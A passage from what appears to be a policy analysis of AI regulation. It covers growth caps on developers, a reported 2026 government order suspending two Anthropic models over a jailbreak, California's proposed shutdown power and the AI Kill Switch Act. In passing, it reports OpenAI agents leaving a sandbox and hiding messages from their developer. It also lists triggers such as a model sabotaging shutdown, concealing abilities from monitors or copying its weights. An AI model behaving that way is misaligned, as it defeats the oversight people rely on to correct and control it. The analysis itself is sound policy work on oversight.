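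In other ways, a developer is easier to close than a bank. The failure of one bank can make people withdraw their savings from healthy banks. If Tarn closed, its customers would go to its competitors. They could also go back to an older model or to doing the work themselves, which is inconvenient but rarely disastrous.

Bank regulators, however, are better prepared for closures than AI regulators are. When Silicon Valley Bank failed, the government guaranteed all of its deposits and moved them to a temporary bank it controlled, so customers could use their money the following Monday. No such arrangement exists for AI. A government could require every large developer to keep a plan for an administrator to run its existing models during a closure, and require hospitals and public agencies to test a substitute for those models each year. These preparations would cost money, but without them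 a developer has good reason to think that the regulator will never close it.

### A growth limit for a frontier developer

A limit on growth can deter a firm more than the threat of closure, because officials are more willing to impose it. Suppose closure would cost a firm $50 billion, but the firm sees only a 0.1% chance of it. The expected cost is $50 million. If a limit on growth would cost $600 million and the firm sees a 30% chance of it, the expected cost is $180 million, more than three times as much. A limit on growth also avoids much of the deterrence trap that restricts the use of very large fines.

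A frontier developer's growth depends more on better models than on the size of its balance sheet. A regulator could adapt the Wells Fargo asset cap by limiting how much computing power Tarn uses to train a new model, or by barring it from releasing one. Neither restriction has a track record like that of the bank's cap. Tarn would keep selling Heron, so the hospital would lose nothing at first.

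The cost to Tarn would grow as competitors released better models. On the earlier assumptions, Heron earns about $580 million in profit a month. If the limit cut that profit by 5% in the first month, 10% in the second and so on, Tarn would lose about $610 million over six months and $2.3 billion over a year, which is more than the maximum European fine. Tarn would have the strongest reason to cooperate in the early months, when it could still avoid most of this loss.

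A bar on releases is easier to enforce, since a new product is public. But like a release licence, it wouldn't cover models that Tarn uses only internally. A cap on training compute would cover those, but computing power is harder to measure than a bank's assets, and Tarn could split the work among several training runs. The regulator would need access to the company's computing records and a rule for counting related runs together. Either limit should exempt security fixes, much as the Federal Reserve exempted emergency loans.

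Neither limit makes an existing model safer. If Heron is breaking into computers, officials have to restrict or withdraw it. A growth limit suits a company with poor monitoring or management but tolerable current products, which is roughly how the Federal Reserve saw Wells Fargo.

The biggest difference from banking is how long a firm can survive a limit on its growth. Wells Fargo could survive seven years without growing because people seldom change banks. A frontier developer that released nothing new for two years might lose most of its customers and researchers. A long limit would therefore amount to closure, and officials would hesitate to impose it for the same reasons they hesitate to close a firm. A limit on an AI developer should instead last months, with a short list of repairs and a deadline for the outside reviewer. For example, if Tarn had to restore its monitoring and detect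 19 of 20 staged escapes, the regulator could check this within a few weeks and let training resume.

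## Can a government stop a model quickly and fairly? The 2026 order against Anthropic

A growth limit gives a badly run developer months to improve, but if a model is about to help someone attack a power grid, officials need to stop it within hours, probably before they have proved anything. The main evidence on whether a government can act this quickly and fairly is what happened to Anthropic's two most capable models in June 2026.

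### Eighteen days in June

At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an order to suspend all foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Officials believed that someone had found a "jailbreak", a way round a model's safeguards, that could let people without approval use Fable's hacking abilities. Late that evening, Anthropic switched both models off for all its customers (Fortune, 2026) but left its older models running.

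Selected organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic made commitments to the government. In a notice reproduced by Willison (2026), Anthropic promised to start restoring access the next day.

The government can therefore very quickly stop a model that runs on the developer's own servers. Anthropic complied within hours, while the nuclear regulator took about a week to close Peach Bottom after the tip about sleeping operators. The stop was also expensive. On Tarn's figures, 18 days without a leading model would cost about $350 million in profit, more than the penalties in any of the state laws.

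### How a rule about foreigners cut off Americans

The government never published the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* concludes that the order's legal basis was most likely the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department control exports of technology with both civilian and military uses. Under this law, officials can privately send a company an "is-informed" letter, which tells it that it needs a licence for an activity that may involve the development of weapons of mass destruction. They regularly send these letters to American chip companies about particular customers in China, but none before this order had covered every foreigner in the world.

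American export law also treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. The order therefore covered a French engineer in San Francisco as well as a customer in Paris. It even covered Anthropic's foreign employees, who may have included some of the people best placed to repair the safeguards.

Anthropic would have had to verify every user's nationality to keep serving Americans, according to ICT Business' *US Government Orders Suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Models*. It had no way to do this at short notice. Many people use a model through another company's product, so Anthropic may not know who they are. Wilful violations of the 2018 law can bring up to 20 years in prison, which gave the company a strong reason to shut off everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable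 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers to consider whether they now need controls that check users' nationality. With such controls, a similar order could leave access open to Americans willing to prove their citizenship.

Transformer argues that officials knew all this and used the export rule to take the models off the market altogether. That is plausible, because an official told Axios that the administration had already tried and failed to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. But if the aim was to stop criminals from using the jailbreak, nationality was a strange test, since an American could misuse Fable as easily as a foreigner. It is also unclear what a method for finding software flaws had to do with weapons of mass destruction, if that was the legal basis.

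Anthropic would have found these points hard to raise in court. The 2018 law exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules that let companies challenge federal agencies, although a company can still argue that an order violates the Constitution.

### The evidence for the order

The government's reasons are known only second-hand. The official who spoke to Axios said Fable had to stay locked down until the government had strengthened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. This is a sensible reason for delay if a model finds security flaws faster than officials can repair them. But the condition depended on the state of the government's computers, so Anthropic could do little to satisfy it.

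According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and officials had offered only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. The jailbreak essentially involved asking Fable to read a particular set of code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model found a few minor, known flaws. The company said that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same without any jailbreak.

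Anthropic also pointed to its testing before release, in which the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and private organisations had helped it attack Fable's safeguards for thousands of hours in total. Nobody had found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of hacking abilities. The company expected somebody eventually would, so it monitored use of the model and kept customer data for 30 days to help catch successful attacks.

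Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, and officials may have had secret evidence of something worse. But an independent laboratory could easily check the company's main technical claim by giving the same code to several models and comparing the flaws they found. If GPT-5.5 did as well as Fable, withdrawing Fable alone would have provided very little protection.

The company argued more broadly that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop essentially all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. This is a good argument against a rule that forbids any jailbreak, because no developer can guarantee that none exists, but it is weaker against a rule based on what a jailbreak lets people do. A narrow jailbreak that let anyone break into hospitals would be a good reason to restrict a model, even if the rest of its safeguards held.

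Anthropic didn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe models, but it wanted Congress to create a transparent and fair process for using that power, based on technical facts. In *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook*, Hendrix (2026) also treats the order as evidence that the United States needs a more stable regulatory system.

### Was Anthropic singled out?

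The Department of War had designated Anthropic a supply chain risk in February, so some people suspected the June order was another attempt to punish the company. Just Security noted that the government hadn't explained why it had restricted only Anthropic's models. That omission looks worse if other models really could find the same flaws.

The best evidence against the suspicion came two weeks later, when the government asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to partners that officials had approved. On 29 June, Lee took this as a sign that the June order was part of an industry-wide policy. OpenAI was still treated better in one important respect, because it had to delay a release, while Anthropic had to withdraw products from existing customers. Anthropic may be partly responsible for the difference, if it really refused an earlier request to pause.

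Sam Altman objected to officials picking the customers. His worry is reasonable, since early access to a powerful model can be valuable to a bank or a software company, and officials could use it to reward their friends. But if defenders are to get a hacking model before everyone else, someone has to choose who gets it, and a developer may favour its biggest clients. A published rule would help with both problems. For example, the government could approve any organisation that runs critical infrastructure and passes a security check, and give reasons when it refuses one.

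By early December, still no law specifically covered the practice. The Commerce Department kept its export powers, so it could send another developer a letter like the one Anthropic received at any time. Just Security had warned in June that, without broader safety rules, the department might have no alternative to such private, one-off orders.

Secrecy can also protect companies with good political connections. Lau and colleagues describe a New York Times report about Megaspeed, a major Nvidia customer that the Commerce Department suspected of smuggling chips. Commerce agents investigated for months until Nvidia's lawyers contacted them, and the case then went to the Justice Department. A Commerce spokesman said the department had followed proper procedure. Outsiders can't easily check that, and they can't tell whether officials would have withdrawn Fable if a friendlier company had made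 it.

### California's proposed shutdown order

The report that Governor Newsom released in November recommends giving state officials the power to stop models in an emergency. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they could use it if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control of a model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat.

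The order would take effect at once. A developer could challenge it and ask a court for a temporary injunction, but filing a lawsuit wouldn't suspend it. Officials would have to lift the order once the imminent danger passed. The state's Office of Emergency Services would then investigate what happened and update its safety guidance.

Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* explains that the state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain a grave danger, such as a threat to life or a major cyberattack. Developers would also have to plan for a shutdown with the companies that supply their computing power, including how to stop training runs, disable autonomous agents and restrict access to models. Independent organisations would test the plans regularly, partly to check that a model couldn't resist the shutdown or copy itself to other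 servers.

These preparations may matter as much as the legal power. Anthropic could easily stop selling two models, but stopping agents already running on other people's computers is harder. The report says models running on independent servers elsewhere would be difficult to disable, and it treats a complete shutdown as a last resort.

The trigger still leaves officials a lot of discretion. State law defines catastrophic risk, so the first half is fairly clear, although people can disagree about whether a threat is imminent. "A serious risk of loss of control" is much vaguer. It could describe an agent that has left its sandbox and is hiding messages from its developer, as OpenAI's agents did, or merely a model that ignored an instruction during a test. Legislators should list some observable events that count, such as an agent copying its weights without permission.

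California can't issue such orders until legislators approve the proposal. CalMatters reports that Newsom's successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law". Legislators can introduce bills from 7 December.

### The June case under California's procedure

Suppose California had already had this power in June, and state officials had received the report about Fable:

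1. They take the jailbreak to Anthropic and ask it to contain the danger. Anthropic gets the demonstration itself, where federal officials gave it only a verbal account. The state might argue that the company had already refused to act when it declined to pause the release. But declining to postpone a launch is different from refusing to repair a specific flaw.
2. If Anthropic doesn't act, officials need compelling evidence that meets the trigger. The reported danger was that people would misuse the model, so the state would have to rely on an imminent catastrophe and not on a loss of control. Finding a few minor flaws that people already knew about falls far short of this. Unless officials had much stronger evidence, the procedure would probably end here without an order.
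3. If they do have such evidence, they look for the least restrictive measure. They might make Anthropic block the technique, or turn off Fable's ability to analyse code for unvetted users. They would have to justify stopping Mythos 5 separately, because the reported jailbreak concerned Fable. A ban based on nationality would be hard to defend.
4. The order takes effect immediately, as it did in June. Customers lose the restricted features, but most can go on using Fable for other work.
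5. Anthropic asks a judge for an injunction. The judge can examine the evidence, in private if it would help hackers. In June the company had to negotiate with the government that had just shut down its models.
6. Officials lift the order when the imminent danger is over. A tested repair should normally be enough, so Anthropic would have some control over how long the order lasted.
7. The Office of Emergency Services investigates. If the jailbreak turns out to have been harmless, officials can use the findings to avoid repeating the mistake.

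The most important difference is at the second step, where California would probably have left both models on the market. The third step would matter most in a closer case, because it would let officials deal with a real danger without switching everything off.

California's procedure wouldn't have protected Anthropic from the federal government, which could still have sent the same letter. A state agency may also lack the secret intelligence that shows a threat is real. If California orders a company to stop serving customers in Texas, the company will probably argue that the state has exceeded its powers. A federal law would avoid this last problem.

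### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a federal bill on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the Hugging Face attack. The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require large developers to keep the technical ability to shut down their models or cut off particular users. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a developer to use it after a "covered incident". Four kinds of event would count:

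- A model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- A model does something its developer or operator didn't intend and causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage.
- A model conceals an ability, intention or action from a system that monitors it or can shut it down.
- A model pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend. The bill calls this a loss-of-control scenario.

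The Secretary would first consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The developer would have to preserve the model's weights and activity records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. Officials would then check the developer's compliance themselves and report to Congress.

A developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force during the review. If the Secretary didn't answer within five days, the request would fail automatically. The developer could also go to a federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days of the order. The penalty for defying the order would be up to $20 million a day, just above the $19 million in daily profit that Tarn earns from its model. The government would have to hold a hearing before imposing that penalty, but it could also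 ask a court to enforce the order.

The four events are much more specific than California's trigger, which makes the power harder to abuse, but officials would have to wait until one of them had happened. The bill also wouldn't cover the June case, because using a jailbreak to find software flaws isn't a covered incident unless the model also does one of the four things. That may be the right result for a minor jailbreak, but it would be wrong if officials learned that criminals were about to use a model against a hospital.

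The bill might not cover the Hugging Face attack that prompted it either. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that covered incidents must happen outside "red-teaming or other structured testing". The attack began during a test. Officials could argue that the bill's definition of red-teaming requires a controlled environment, which the agents had left. OpenAI could answer that this was still "other structured testing". Congress could settle the matter by ending the exemption when a model reaches a computer outside the test.

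The bill may also miss new models. A developer must have earned at least $500 million "from such technology" in the previous calendar year. If "such technology" means the particular model, no model released this year would qualify. The Secretary could probably fix this, because the bill requires an annual update of the definitions, but counting the developer's revenue from all its models would be better.

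Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before the current session ends in January. It was still in committee in late November.

### Acting too early and acting too late

Officials who stop a harmless model hurt its developer and customers, but waiting for certainty could allow a disaster. A rough calculation helps show how much evidence they should need. Suppose officials suspect that Tarn's model Heron could cause a $100 billion disaster. If they are right, there is a 2% chance of it on each day that Heron stays on sale. If s is the probability that they are right, a day's delay has an expected cost of

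s × 2% × $100 billion = s × $2 billion

A shutdown costs Tarn $19 million a day in profit. If it costs customers the same amount, the total is $38 million a day, and stopping Heron is better than doing nothing when s is above 1.9%.

Now suppose officials could switch off one feature at a third of the cost and remove 90% of the danger. This is worthwhile if s is above about 0.7%. Stopping all of Heron would remove the last 10% of the danger but cost another $25 million a day, which is worthwhile only if s is above about 13%. A duty to use the least restrictive measure therefore lets officials act on weaker evidence and reserves a complete shutdown for cases where they are fairly confident or nothing milder would work.

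The numbers are invented, and a smaller possible disaster would raise all three thresholds. If the worst plausible outcome is $1 billion in damage, a full shutdown fails the test even when officials are certain, because a day's delay has an expected cost of only $20 million. It therefore matters a great deal whether Fable's jailbreak made anything new possible.

If officials act on a 2% suspicion, they will be wrong 49 times out of 50. They can accept that many mistakes only if they correct them quickly. On these assumptions, a mistaken order costs about $680 million if it lasts 18 days and $190 million if it lasts five. A fast review after the order avoids most of that cost without delaying the initial response.

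American constitutional law allows this approach. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining and Reclamation Association* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let inspectors stop a dangerous mining operation immediately, without a prior hearing. The operator could get a prompt hearing afterwards, and officials had to answer a request for temporary relief within five days. The Kill Switch Act has the same five-day limit, but it treats silence as refusal, so officials can meet the deadline by doing nothing. Requiring a written answer would prevent this.

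Wrongful shutdowns, like very large fines, also give developers a reason not to look for problems or report them. Competitors have a reason to report problems in each other's models, and could exaggerate them. Officials should therefore try to reproduce a reported jailbreak before acting, unless the danger is too urgent to wait a few hours.

### Limiting political use

No procedure can stop a government from choosing a target for political reasons, but a good one makes this harder to hide. The simplest safeguard is to test competing models the same way. If officials withdraw Fable because it can find certain flaws, they should have to show that GPT-5.5 can't find them, or restrict both. They should also give the developer written reasons with the order, and publish those reasons soon afterwards without the dangerous details.

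The Kill Switch Act would do only part of this. The three officials involved in an order all serve the president, and the first appeal goes back to the official who issued it. The bill requires a report to Congress but sets no deadline. An independent expert panel could confirm the technical finding within a day or two, which would make it harder to invent a danger. The panel would be less useful if officials ignored a real danger in a friendly company's model, because competitors can't appeal against a failure to issue an order.

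Shutdown orders should also expire. An American federal court can issue an emergency restraining order without hearing the other side, but the order normally lapses after 14 days unless the judge extends it. Under the same rule, the June order would have ended on 26 June unless the government had persuaded a judge to extend it. To get an extension, the government would have had to present its evidence against Fable to someone outside the administration, and Anthropic could have replied.
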